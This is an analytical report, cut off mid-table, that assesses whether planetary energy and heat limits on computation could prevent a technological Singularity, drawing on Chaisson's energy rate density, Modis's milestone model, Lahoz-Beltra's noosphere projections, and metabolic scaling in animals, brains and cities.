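# Energy and complexity limits on planet-scale computation as a barrier to a technological Singularity

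## The argument and its terms

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by machines that improve themselves, changes faster than people can follow or predict. The mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and the phrase now refers to AI systems designing better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularized the word "Singularity", and wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In his 2005 book *The Singularity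 Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil projected the exponential growth of computing power forward and predicted the Singularity for 2045. Some people now use the word more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was already in the singularity.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field, and some authors require it to exceed all of humanity combined. In most versions of Good's story, a machine at or slightly above AGI level starts the loop, which then produces a superintelligence. A physical limit could therefore prevent superintelligence even if AGI is possible.

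Several authors think that energy sets such a limit. They are concerned with planet-scale computation, meaning computing whose power use or waste heat is a noticeable share of the Earth's own energy flows. Anders Sandberg's *Jupiter brains* also reviews other constraints on machines that large, including memory density, component speed, the pull of gravity on very big structures and the delay in sending signals across them. But energy is the constraint that connects a computer's size to the planet it stands on, and it has produced the most specific predictions.

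### Units

A joule is about the energy it takes to lift an apple one metre. A watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a 10-watt LED bulb uses 600 joules a minute. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as adding 3.20 and 1.95. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine does each second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1 kilometre and 1,000 kilometres differ by three orders of magnitude.

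The energy efficiency of computing is the number of operations a machine performs per joule. Computing speed is energy efficiency multiplied by power. For example, a machine that draws 1,000 watts and performs 10^12 FLOP per joule runs at 10^15 FLOP/s.

Much of the argument also depends on maintenance power, which is the power, in watts, that a system needs to keep working at its present size. For an adult's body, this is roughly the food energy needed each day to keep weight steady. For a data centre, it includes the power needed to run the chips, cool them and replace parts that fail.

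### The premises

The case against the Singularity then runs as follows.

1. A more complex system needs more power to maintain.
2. A planet can supply only so much power and shed only so much heat.
3. Any computing system on the planet therefore has a ceiling on its complexity.
4. A technological Singularity, or AGI, needs more complexity than that ceiling allows.

If all four hold, neither can happen on this planet. This report reconstructs the list from the work of authors who each defend part of it, mostly for their own purposes.

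Premise 1, that complexity requires power, has the most defenders. Tainter (2011), in *Energy, complexity, and sustainability*, applies it to human societies, which he says add complexity to solve problems and must then use more resources. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* extends it to evolving systems in general, and Chaisson (2012) even measures complexity by energy flow.

On premise 2, the limit on power and heat, Nachtrieb and Smith list five limits to the growth of AI data centres (summarised in DSHR's Blog, 2026). One of them, the "Kelvin Limit", would constrain growth even if energy were unlimited, because all the energy people use ends up as waste heat.

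*The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution* (2016) gives a version of the ceiling in premise 3, an upper bound on how fast human civilisation can compute if it stays on the Earth's surface and powers its computers with sunlight alone.

Premise 4, that the Singularity lies above the ceiling, has fewer and more hesitant supporters. According to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues argue that AI must become superhuman before computing's power demand exceeds the sunlight reaching the planet. Stiefel and Coggan base their argument on the energy a superintelligence would need. The forum post *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* bases its argument on the energy each operation uses and on the claim that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it.

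These premises fit together less neatly than the list suggests. The argument holds only if "complexity" has the same meaning in all of them, but Tainter's example is the Roman Empire, while the sunlight bound limits operations per second, which are not the same as complexity on most definitions. The bound also does not apply to a civilisation that runs nuclear reactors as well.

There is also a gap in the step to premise 3, which a little algebra brings out. Let C stand for a system's complexity and P for its maintenance power, and suppose that

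P = a × C^β.

Here a sets the general price level, and β, the scaling exponent, sets how the price of each unit changes with size. Above 1, cost per unit rises as the system grows; below 1, it falls. If the planet can spare at most P_max, the ceiling is

C_max = (P_max / a)^(1/β).

Doubling the available power doubles the ceiling when β is 1, raises it by only 41% when β is 2, and multiplies it by about 2.5 when β is 0.75. Any positive β gives a ceiling, but a larger β makes it harder to raise. The ceiling also depends on the coefficient a. Halving a, for instance with chips that do the same work on half the energy, raises the ceiling exactly as much as doubling the planet's power would. The ceiling is therefore fixed only if a has a lower limit that engineering cannot get below. The argument needs this assumption, but it is not among the four premises.

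### Neighbouring arguments

A few objections to the Singularity resemble this one but rest on different grounds. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) also concludes that complexity has a maximum, and that the world is now at that maximum. His evidence is a list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe rather than an energy budget. By his reckoning, the runaway trend should have produced five more milestones since he first made the argument some 20 years earlier, but he finds none.

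*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses "complexity" in the computer science sense, meaning the number of steps an algorithm needs as its problem grows. Some problems need so many steps that even exponentially faster machines would make little headway on them, even if electricity were free.

Peacock (2017), in *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity*, comes closer in subject, but he worries that climate change and exhausted resources will undermine the biosphere on which technology depends. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) accepts that physics limits machine intelligence but doubts that heat is the limit that matters. It suggests that the speed of light is a much stricter limit, because a mind spread over a large network responds slowly. This delay bears directly on one of Vinge's routes to the Singularity, in which a large computer network and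 its users "wake up" together.

### The nearest thing to a single statement

No paper appears to make the whole argument about planet-scale computing systems in those words. The closest is *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor* (2018) by Lahoz-Beltra, a biomathematician in Madrid. "Noosphere" is a term from the 1920s for a layer of human thought around the Earth, which Lahoz-Beltra identifies with the Internet.

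Lahoz-Beltra argues that a human-machine superintelligence would emerge on the Internet, which is built out of cities, industry and machines and shares their need for energy. In his account, civilisations that outgrow their energy budgets collapse unless they find a more efficient technology in time. Kurzweil's exponential curves assume that resources never run out, but Lahoz-Beltra argues that the Internet's will. He starts from 1,000 exabytes of stored data (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes), doubling every two years, and an Internet that draws 30 billion watts, the output of 30 nuclear power stations and about 2% of the world's electricity. He projects that the Internet will use 66% of all electricity by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. By 2062 it would use all of it, the output of 1,500 stations, and the noosphere would collapse.

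The arithmetic does not support this. His electricity figures rise in a straight line, by 30 power stations a year from 2013, although his model is exponential. If power use had doubled every two years along with the data, the Internet would have reached 100% in about 2024. The equation in his appendix doubles roughly every four months and would reach 100% in two years. The storage figures also conflict. They are about 10^17 exabytes in 2030 but only 4.3 × 10^12 in 2045, and the latter figure fits a doubling every year.

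Even the linear projection, the slowest-growing of these, put the Internet at 24% of world electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI at 1.5% that year. AI is only part of the Internet's load, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. The model leaves out the fall in the energy requirement a. In an undated essay, *Energy requirements of the singularity*, Sandberg notes that the number of computations per joule had been doubling about every 1.57 years, while the world's general-purpose computing capacity doubled about every 18 months. The two trends nearly cancelled, so total energy use hardly changed.

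Lahoz-Beltra, who comes closest to making the full argument, does not claim an absolute barrier. He calls the Singularity unattainable "with current technology". To get around this, he proposes that the network grow and shrink with the available electricity, as a fox population does with its supply of rabbits, and run on machines that use far less energy, for which he sketches a speculative design with DNA as memory. In an earlier version under the same title (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014), he states outright that he does not deny the possibility of a Singularity.

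### Ceiling, pace and date

He predicts a delay in the Singularity, which is easy to mistake for a claim that it cannot happen. An energy limit could cap the final capability of machines, slow the growth of that capability, or postpone the day it passes some threshold. These are separate conclusions, and evidence for one may not support another.

Suppose that capability doubles every year and that the Singularity needs 100 times today's level. Without a ceiling, capability reaches that threshold in 6.6 years. With a ceiling at 50 times today's level, it never does. With a ceiling at a million times today's level, and growth slowing along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as capability approaches it, the threshold is reached about an hour late. Slower growth can cause a long delay even without a ceiling. If capability doubles every two years, reaching the threshold takes 13.3 years.

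The four premises support the argument's conclusion only if the ceiling on computation is below the level a Singularity would require. It is easy to grant that a finite planet has some ceiling, but showing that it is that low requires numerical estimates. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives one reason to think the ceiling is high: chips might gain about six orders of magnitude of effective compute (computing power adjusted for software improvements) by approaching the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release.

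Part of the literature uses a stricter definition of a singularity, which is much easier to rule out. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines an AI singularity as "finite-time blow-up", in which capability becomes infinite by a definite date, and looks for measurable conditions, including limits on power, that would rule it out. If capability I grows at a rate kI, the growth is exponential and I stays finite at every moment, however large it gets. If it grows at a rate kI², because smarter machines improve themselves disproportionately faster, then starting from I₀ it reaches infinity at time 1/(kI₀). A bounded power supply would prevent this, as long as capability cannot rise without limit on a fixed amount of power.

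But hardly anyone who expects a Singularity expects a literal infinity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) grants that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict mathematical sense, but also allows that a singularity may already be unavoidable. These statements are compatible because growth can level off well short of infinity and still leave people far behind, which is all that the definition at the head of this section requires. Sandberg, who sorts the singularity into nine kinds, makes a similar point about energy. He holds that a singularity's energy demand cannot be infinite, but that we can infer little else from physics about how large it would be.

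The following sections take the premises roughly in order. They begin with premise 1, the energy that complexity requires, covering first the definitions that tie complexity to energy flow and then the upkeep of organisms, cities, societies and very large computers. The section on the minimum energy for computation tests the unstated assumption that such a minimum exists. The section on how much computing the Earth can power and cool tests premise 2 and gives figures for the ceiling in premise 3. Two sections cover premise 4, one on the human brain as a measure of the resources AI must use and one on whether a limit on computing is also a limit on AGI or the Singularity.

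## Complexity and how it is tied to energy flow

Premise 1 is that a more complex system needs more power to maintain. Whether this is true depends on the definition of complexity, which scientists have never agreed on. Modis mentions a list of 31 definitions that the writer John Horgan gave in *Scientific American* in 1995. The relevant ones measure the length of a system's description, the number of parts and connections, or the flow of energy that maintains a structure. Only the last includes the power needed to maintain the system.

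### Descriptions, parts and flows

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses has close to the maximum, because there is almost certainly no shorter way to describe it than to list every toss. By this measure, random noise is more complex than a novel of the same length. Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a different measure, "effective complexity", which counts only the non-random information. An object can keep either kind of complexity without using power, as a flash drive does when it stores data unplugged.

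Counting parts and interactions comes closer to the everyday meaning of complexity. The astrophysicist Chaisson (2015) starts from a similar idea in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, where he describes complexity as intricacy and variety among a system's interacting parts. A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the possible connections. But the count is the same whether or not the system is running. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, gives the Intel 8080 chip 6,000 transistors and the Pentium II 7.5 million, and those counts don't change when the chips are unplugged and draw no power.

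A running cost does appear once parts wear out. If a system has N parts, each lasting a time L and taking energy E to replace, repairs need an average power of

P = N × E / L.

This rises with the number of parts, as premise 1 requires. It also halves if the parts last twice as long.

Energy enters by definition only with the dissipative structure, a term from the chemist Ilya Prigogine. It means a pattern that exists only while energy passes through it, such as a flame, a convection current or a living cell. The reasoning rests on entropy, which is roughly the number of ways a system's parts could be arranged without any visible difference, and so a measure of disorder. Every process inside the system produces entropy at some rate σ, which is never negative. To stay as ordered as it is, the system must export entropy equally fast. If its energy arrives in a nearly entropy-free form, such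 as electricity, and leaves as heat at temperature T, then the export is P/T and the power it needs is

P = T × σ.

An adult who gives off about 130 watts of heat at a skin temperature of 306 kelvin exports around 0.4 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, and the body's structure fails without food.

This shows that such a system needs some power, but not that a more intricate one needs more, because σ depends on how wasteful the system is as well as how elaborate it is. For example, a candle flame gives off several tens of watts, more than a human brain does. Fred Spier, in a passage reposted as P2P Foundation's *Power Density*, credits Prigogine and Isabelle Stengers with the view that complexity emerges when energy flows through matter. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* accepts this with the qualification that energy flow is necessary for complexity but not sufficient.

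### Energy rate density

Chaisson goes further and uses the flow itself as the measure. His energy rate density is the power flowing through a system divided by its mass:

Φ = P / m.

Chaisson prefers energy rate density to measures based on information or entropy because scientists can agree on how to measure energy. He uses genomes to show why information is a difficult measure of complexity. Humans have about 3.2 billion base pairs of DNA, while the lungfish has 133 billion. Humans also have about 22,300 genes, fewer than the banana (37,000) or the apple (57,000). He divides power by mass because total power would rank any star above any animal. The Sun emits 4 × 10^26 watts but has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kilograms, so it emits only 0.0002 watts per kilogram.

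Chaisson mostly uses ergs per second per gram. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, and 1 watt per kilogram equals 10,000 erg/s/g. The values below come from his 2015 paper and his 2012 *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*.

| System | Watts per kilogram | Erg/s/g |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 | 2 |
| Plants | 0.1 to 1 | 10^3 to 10^4 |
| Animals | 0.5 to 10 | 5 × 10^3 to 10^5 |
| Human body | 2 | 2 × 10^4 |
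| Human brain | 15 to 20 | 1.5 to 2 × 10^5 |
| Laptop computer | 28 | 2.8 × 10^5 |
| Human society | 50 | 5 × 10^5 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 8,200 | 8.2 × 10^7 |

A 1.4-kilogram brain running on 20 watts uses 14.3 watts per kilogram, or 1.4 × 10^5 erg/s/g. Almost all of that power goes to maintenance. According to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), blood flow in an idle brain is at most 10% lower than in one busy with a task.

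The order across the whole table, from stars to plants to animals to brains and societies, looks right mostly by intuition, since Chaisson has no independent measure of complexity to check it against. *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* starts from the proposition that complexity generally rises with evolution, which Chaisson says "seems indisputable".

The order is much less convincing when the systems compared are similar. In the 2012 paper, a person fishing uses 3 watts per kilogram, a violinist 5, someone cutting trees 8 and a cyclist 20. Chaisson reads these figures as evidence that more complex activities take more energy, but the figure for felling a tree is higher than the one for playing the violin. Mouse brains run at about 10 watts per kilogram and human brains at 15, and the figure stays roughly constant across mammals whose brains vary a thousandfold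 in size. Birds have higher values than people. Chaisson regards outliers as inevitable and says that the overall trend matters more than any single value. That is a reasonable defence of a broad historical pattern, but Premise 1 needs a rule that holds for one kind of system, computers, as it grows.

### The microprocessor problem

Microprocessors are the hardest case. A chip that draws 100 watts through one square centimetre of silicon three-quarters of a millimetre thick contains about 0.17 grams of silicon. Its energy rate density is therefore roughly 570,000 watts per kilogram, or close to 10^10 erg/s/g, which is about 40,000 times the brain's. *Free Energy Rate Density and Self-organization in Complex Systems* (2015) divides a processor's power by the area of its silicon instead of its mass, on the grounds that the two are proportional. This allows comparisons between chips, but not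 between a chip and a brain.

Chaisson uses the mass of the whole computer, which lowers its score to the brain's level. He has "no qualms" about some inventions still scoring above human bodies and brains, and says his measure is one of complexity, not necessarily intelligence. Computers score well because they process data quickly, and jets score even higher because they contain computers and also have to fly.

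The reply is consistent, but it does not make the measure useful for the argument against the Singularity. If a fighter jet is several hundred times as complex as a brain but less intelligent, then a limit on this kind of complexity implies little about intelligence, and premise 4 needs a limit that constrains intelligence. The reply is also circular, since the main reason for calling the jet so complex is its energy rate density. A hair dryer is just a fan and a hot wire, but one that weighs half a kilogram and draws 1,500 watts has an energy rate density of 3,000 watts per kilogram, about 200 times that of the brain.

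The result also depends strongly on what is counted as part of the system. The score for the bare silicon is some 20,000 times that for a laptop. For society, Chaisson counts the mass of the people but not their buildings and roads. Each person's share of the world's power is about 2,600 watts, so adding ten tonnes of infrastructure per person would cut society's score from 50 watts per kilogram to 0.26, which is in the range for plants.

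Even a perfect version of the measure would not produce the ceiling in premise 3. Energy rate density is a ratio, and a million identical laptops have the same ratio as one. A planet's limited power supply restricts the number of laptops it can run but not their watts per kilogram, which engineers can raise by making each laptop lighter. Chaisson does believe in a different upper limit, because too much energy flowing through a given mass destroys the system. He expects that tightly packed chips will one day risk burning themselves up, which is a problem of cooling a small object. He does not consider this a barrier to the Singularity, which he describes as one evolutionary milestone among many and "indeed near".

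### Has complexity already peaked?

Modis's claim that complexity is now at its maximum rests on a definition under which it can fall. He treats entropy as a system's information content, and complexity as its capacity to take in information at a given time. His model is a cup of coffee with cream, which Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and a colleague simulated in 2014. Cream floating on coffee is easy to describe, and so is the uniform mixture at the end, but the swirls in between are hard. Entropy climbs throughout along an S-shaped curve, steepest in the middle, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis therefore proposes that complexity behaves like the rate at which entropy grows:

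C = dS/dt.

Modis applies this to history using 28 milestones, drawn from thirteen lists of great events, that run from the Big Bang to the Internet and the human genome. He assumes that all are equally important and sets the complexity each one added at 1 divided by the number of years until the next. His milestone of 1900 (modern physics, radio, the car) came 50 years before the one that includes the transistor and the structure of DNA, so it scores 0.02. An S-curve fitted to the running total has its midpoint, where complexity peaks, at the 28th milestone, in the 1990s. The same curve places the next milestones in 2033 and 2078, with longer gaps after that. An exponential curve would have placed five between 2009 and 2021, the five that Modis finds missing.

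Critics can fairly object that the milestones are hand-picked. Modis partly answers this by showing that the curves hardly change if he drops the first two, which are cosmic events. The choice of milestones matters far more at the recent end, where the gaps are short. The 1950 milestone combines the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA, the Cold War and Sputnik. Splitting it into milestones at 1945 and 1957 gives the 12-year gap between them a score of 0.083, more than three times the value at his supposed peak. Counting smartphones or large language models as milestones would likewise supply some of the missing five. The case for an S-curve over an exponential is thin anyway, because by Modis's own account the two fit about equally well except at the latest data point.

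The coffee analogy is also weak because it describes a closed system, which settles into a uniform state. The Earth takes in sunlight and sheds heat, and Modis acknowledges that his milestones describe an open system.

On premise 1, Modis's formula contains no energy term. It measures the pace of change, so a city that never changed would have zero complexity but still need electricity. If S were thermodynamic entropy, dS/dt would be civilisation's power use divided by temperature, and complexity would rise with power by definition. Modis sets the physical definitions aside as not relevant, but under the thermodynamic one complexity has not peaked, since world power use is growing by about 2% a year according to Chaisson (2014). Chaisson also rejects the inference that slower growth leads to decline. He fits S-curves to energy rate density itself, which levels off at its highest value and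 stays there. Modis fits one to the accumulated total, so his complexity is the slope of the curve and must fall back towards zero.

### A city as a computer file

In his "crisis of the noosphere" paper, Lahoz-Beltra cites some evidence from the city-building game *SimCity 3000* on how complexity grows with size. Samuel Arbesman used the saved file sizes of a small set of the game's cities as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. File size rose in proportion to population. Lahoz-Beltra suggests that the same method could give a minimum value for the complexity of the "technosphere", his term for the world's machines, cities and industry.

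The evidence is weak, in part because nobody measured any energy. The file size is also only an upper bound on the saved game's Kolmogorov complexity, because a better compression program might shrink the file. And the file records only what the game's designers chose to include, which leaves out nearly everything in a real city.

Lahoz-Beltra also cites work on real cities in which electricity use grows in proportion to population. If we read the argument more generously and assume that description length grows in proportion to population too, then power is proportional to complexity, and the scaling exponent β is 1. But bigger cities have more of everything, so supporting premise 1 would require comparing cities of equal population and showing that the more complex ones use more power.

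His own projection for the Internet is inconsistent with the claim he bases on it, that information growth must exhaust the electricity supply. By 2045, stored information grows about 4.3 billion-fold, while the power to run the network grows only 33-fold. Each watt would then support 130 million times as much information as before. The model's faults, however, make the projection useless as a forecast.

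### More power, or more power at fixed efficiency

The clearest evidence on premise 1 comes from Chaisson's list of computers, which he compiled to show energy rate density rising. ENIAC, built in the 1940s, weighed 8.5 tons and drew 50,000 watts. A laptop on the same list weighs 2.2 kilograms, draws 60 watts and, he says, virtually equals the early supercomputers in speed and capability. Total power fell more than 800-fold while the machine became more complex by any ordinary standard. Energy rate density still rose about fourfold because mass fell by an even larger factor than power. Chaisson notes that each generation of computers used less power per transistor.

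So greater complexity does not have to require more power. In the equation P = a × C^β from the previous section, engineers reduced the coefficient a faster than growing complexity C raised the power P. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also criticizes energy flow as a measure of complexity because it ignores efficiency, and finds it paradoxical that the human brain, one of the most complex objects known, needs only about 20 watts.

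A weaker form of Premise 1 is defensible, namely that a more complex working system needs more power at fixed efficiency. How far efficiency gains can offset this depends on the exponent β, because a must fall in inverse proportion to C^β to hold power constant. Suppose that complexity doubles every two years for twenty years. To keep power constant, the machines must become about 1,000 times as efficient if β is 1, and about a million times as efficient if β is 2.

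## The cost of upkeep in organisms, cities and societies

No computer is yet large enough to show how upkeep grows at planetary scale, so any estimate of the exponent for premise 1 has to start from systems that people have measured. Animals have the longest record. In 1783 Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace put a guinea pig in a wire basket surrounded by ice and calculated its heat output from the amount of meltwater. *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems* (Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) converts their result to about 3.7 watts. Cities have a shorter record, but they resemble computers in that people build them.

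### Why an animal stops growing

The physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist published a model of animal growth in 2001 that treats it as an energy budget. As West, Enquist and Brown (2002), in *Modelling universality and scaling*, set it out, a body spends its power B on keeping its existing cells alive and on making new ones:

B = N_c × B_c + E_c × dN_c/dt.

N_c is the number of cells, B_c the power that each cell needs, and E_c the energy it takes to make a cell. The model assumes that the whole body's power is B₀m^(3/4), where m is its mass. If each cell has mass m_c, then N_c = m/m_c, and substituting this into the budget gives

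dm/dt = a m^(3/4) − b m,

with a = B₀m_c/E_c and b = B_c/E_c. (This a measures supply. It is not the price coefficient in P = a × C^β.) The first term is the growth that the incoming power could support, and the second is the part that upkeep takes away. Upkeep rises in proportion to mass while supply rises more slowly, so upkeep eventually catches up. Growth stops at the mass M where a M^(3/4) = b M, which means that M^(1/4) = a/b and

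M = (a/b)^4.

The share of power left for growth at mass m is 1 − (m/M)^(1/4). An animal can put 68% of its power into growth at 1% of its adult mass, but only 16% at half its adult mass. The energy needed to make a cell, E_c, cancels out of a/b, so an animal whose cells took less energy to make would grow faster but no larger. If each cell instead needed 10% less power for upkeep, the adult would be 52% heavier.

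The curve fits well, and with suitable rescaling, the growth records of thirteen animals, from guppies to cows, fall on a single line. But Ilker and colleagues get a similar fit when they replace the exponent 3/4 with 0.55 or 0.95, so the fit is poor evidence for 3/4. A published criticism, *Scaling and universality in ontogenetic growth*, notes that the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had already written a more general equation, with one exponent for supply and another for upkeep. *Metabolic scaling, von Bertalanffy growth and an exponent equation* (2026) finds that his equation fits growth data satisfactorily, though the true exponents are still disputed.

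Treating upkeep as proportional to mass is also a simplification. *Modeling the growth of organisms validates a general relation between metabolic costs* (2018) lets upkeep follow different exponents at different stages, and the share left for growth still falls to zero at the adult mass. According to Ilker and colleagues, upkeep per gram in very young turkeys and quail rises as mass to a power between 0.5 and 1, so the exponent for total upkeep is between 1.5 and 2. This is far steeper than any other scaling in this section, probably because chicks begin to keep themselves warm as they grow.

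### The same budget for a city

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, applied the same reasoning to cities. West was one of them. A city of N people has resources Y₀N^β. It spends R per year to maintain each person and E to add a new one, so

dN/dt = (Y₀/E) N^β − (R/E) N.

With β below 1, the city's population levels off at (Y₀/R)^(1/(1−β)), much as an animal's size does. With β equal to 1, it grows exponentially at the rate (Y₀ − R)/E if Y₀ is larger than R. With β above 1, a city that starts above the population (R/Y₀)^(1/(β−1)) grows faster than exponentially and reaches an infinite population in a finite time, while one that starts below it shrinks. This infinite growth is a mathematical singularity, the "finite-time blow-up" described in the first section.

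Suppose that β is 1.15, that resources start at twice what upkeep requires, and that adding a person takes as many resources as maintaining one for 20 years. The city first grows at 5% a year, and under the equation its population becomes infinite after about 92 years. Steady growth of 5% would make it about 100 times larger in that time.

Bettencourt and colleagues do not expect this, because resources run out first. Without a change in conditions, growth ends in stagnation or collapse. A major innovation can reset the equation and start a new period of growth, but the next crisis arrives sooner because the city is now larger, so innovations must come faster and faster to sustain growth. *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* extends this reasoning to civilisations as a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of alien civilisations. *Save 2050* (Zhang,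 Yuan and Zhang, 2026) suggests that an urban singularity and an AI singularity might occur in the same period, because technology and economic output reinforce each other, but describes this as plausible but not established.

The evidence for the runaway case is weak even for cities. If β is above 1, a large city should always grow by a higher percentage than a small one, since it has more resources per head. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, using global satellite data from 1975 to 2025 and American census records from 1850 to 2020. Large cities grew fastest early in a country's urbanisation, but later on cities of all sizes grew at similar percentage rates, which is what the equation gives when β is 1.

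### When a ceiling exists

Both equations are cases of a more general one. In the city equation β is the exponent of supply, whereas in P = a × C^β it was the exponent of upkeep. To keep them apart, let supply grow as gN^β and upkeep as rN^γ. They are equal at

N* = (g/r)^(1/(γ − β)).

If γ is larger than β, upkeep grows faster than supply. The system has power to spare below the balance point N* and too little above it, so N* is a ceiling on its size. If γ is smaller than β, the system has too little power below N* and a growing surplus above it, so N* is the minimum size for survival. If the exponents are equal, there is no balance point, and the system grows or shrinks indefinitely depending on whether g or r is larger.

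So high upkeep does not by itself limit size. A city whose upkeep rises as N^1.2 can grow forever if its supply rises as N^1.3. A limit on size also does not prove that upkeep is the cause. Ilker and colleagues describe a model by White and others in which reproduction, which begins at maturity, takes a growing share of an animal's energy until growth stops. Its formula for the maximum size has the same form.

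Under premise 2 of the argument against the Singularity, a planet's total energy supply is fixed, so β is zero and the ceiling formula from the first section applies, with γ as its exponent. The table shows the effect of a thousandfold increase in power, with the cost coefficient r unchanged.

| Upkeep exponent γ | Increase in maximum size | Power needed per unit of size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 10,000 times | one tenth as much |
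| 1 | 1,000 times | the same |
| 1.25 | about 250 times | about 4 times as much |

In the first row, the maximum size grows by a factor of 1,000^(1/0.75) = 10^4. This is 40 times the growth in the last row, so the argument is much stronger if upkeep scales with an exponent well above 1.

### Kleiber's law

The best-known measured exponent comes from Max Kleiber, who worked on animal husbandry in California. In 1932 he plotted resting power against body mass for 13 cases ranging from a dove to a steer, and found a best-fit exponent of 0.74. He later popularised 3/4, partly because it was easier to use on a slide rule. The rule that resting power rises as mass to the power of 3/4 became known as Kleiber's law.

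A 4,000-kilogram elephant has 200,000 times the mass of a 20-gram mouse, but under Kleiber's law it needs only about 1/21 as much power per kilogram. If anything, the law is evidence against the idea that large systems take disproportionately more energy to maintain.

This is consistent with the growth equation, where the same 3/4 makes growth stop, because that equation describes one animal growing up, while the comparison here is between adults of different species. As one animal grows, its energy supply rises as the 3/4 power of its mass and its upkeep per gram stays fixed, but upkeep per gram differs between species. *Paradox resolved* (2020), a paper on cancer risk, shows that if a is the same for all mammals, then b must fall as M^(−1/4), so members of larger species use less energy to maintain each gram throughout their growth. An individual mouse cannot grow past its maximum mass,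 but evolution has produced mammals with maximum masses 200,000 times greater by reducing upkeep per gram.

The value of the exponent is still in dispute. Nineteenth-century physiologists expected 2/3, because an animal loses heat through its skin and surface area grows as mass to the 2/3 power. Ilker and colleagues fit a modern survey of about 7,000 measurements and find exponents of 0.73 for mammals, 0.66 for birds and 0.80 for cold-blooded animals. For mammals under 10 kilograms, the exponent is 0.66. For bacteria and their relatives it is 1.11, but the data are so scattered that this is hard to distinguish from 1.

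Across all life, from bacteria to whales, resting power is roughly proportional to mass. The organisms in the survey span 22 orders of magnitude in mass, and 86% of them have a resting power within a factor of ten of 3.9 watts per kilogram. An advocate of the energy ceiling could reasonably use 1 as biology's exponent instead of 3/4, but none of these comparisons between adult organisms supports 1.25.

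Whether a computer should follow the same rule depends on what causes the 3/4 exponent. West, Brown and Enquist explained it by the branching of blood vessels. The smallest vessels, the capillaries, are about the same size in every mammal, so the power a body can use depends on how many it has. The total volume of the vessels rises roughly as the number of capillaries to the 4/3. Blood volume is a fixed share of body mass, so mass rises as power to the 4/3, and power therefore rises as mass to the 3/4. However, the full model predicts a higher exponent for small mammals than for large ones, which is the reverse of what has been measured.

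Metabolic power also scales with mass to the 3/4 power in planarian flatworms, but for a different reason. These worms grow and shrink a lot depending on how much they eat, so biologists can compare large and small members of one species. Power per cell hardly changes with size, but large worms store more fat and other reserves, which makes each cell heavier and lowers power per gram. The exponent comes from this added storage, not because the working parts need less energy. Adding unplugged hard drives to a data center would lower its power per kilogram in the same way.

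Embryos offer a more direct test of premise 1, because they become more complex without becoming larger. An early zebrafish embryo divides from one cell into 1,024 with no significant change in total volume, yet its heat output rises significantly. Ilker and colleagues report that heat output follows the total surface area of the cells rather than their number, perhaps because building and maintaining membranes takes energy. For cells of the same shape in a fixed volume, total surface area grows as the cube root of the number of cells, so 1,024 times as many cells have about 10 times the surface. The extra structure takes more power, but that power grows with the number of cells raised to an exponent of only about 1/3.

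### The upkeep of a brain

Brains are the organs most like computers, and their energy use rises more steeply with size than the body's does. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that a mammal brain's use of oxygen and glucose rises as its volume to the power 0.86 ± 0.03. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral* calculates that a brain 100 times larger needs about 50 times the energy, whereas a body 100 times larger needs about 31 times.

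The number of neurons is probably a better measure of a brain's computing parts than its volume. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Estimated glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%, and the brain's total use rose in proportion to its number of neurons. This contradicted the standard view that larger brains have larger neurons that each use more energy. Six species are a small sample, and the method combines separate measurements of metabolism and cell number. But the result fits Karbowski's if larger brains pack their neurons less densely, so that the number of neurons grows more slowly than volume.

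By this measure the exponent for brains is 1. Energy use grows much more slowly than the number of possible pairs of neurons because most pairs have no direct connection that would need energy.

### What cities use and produce

Different quantities in a city scale with population by different exponents. Bettencourt and colleagues collected data for hundreds of cities in the United States, Germany, China and elsewhere, and fitted an exponent to each quantity separately. The table shows a selection of their results, with the effect of doubling the population in the last column.

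| Quantity | Exponent | 95% interval | Effect of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline sales, US, 2001 | 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.80 | × 1.73 |
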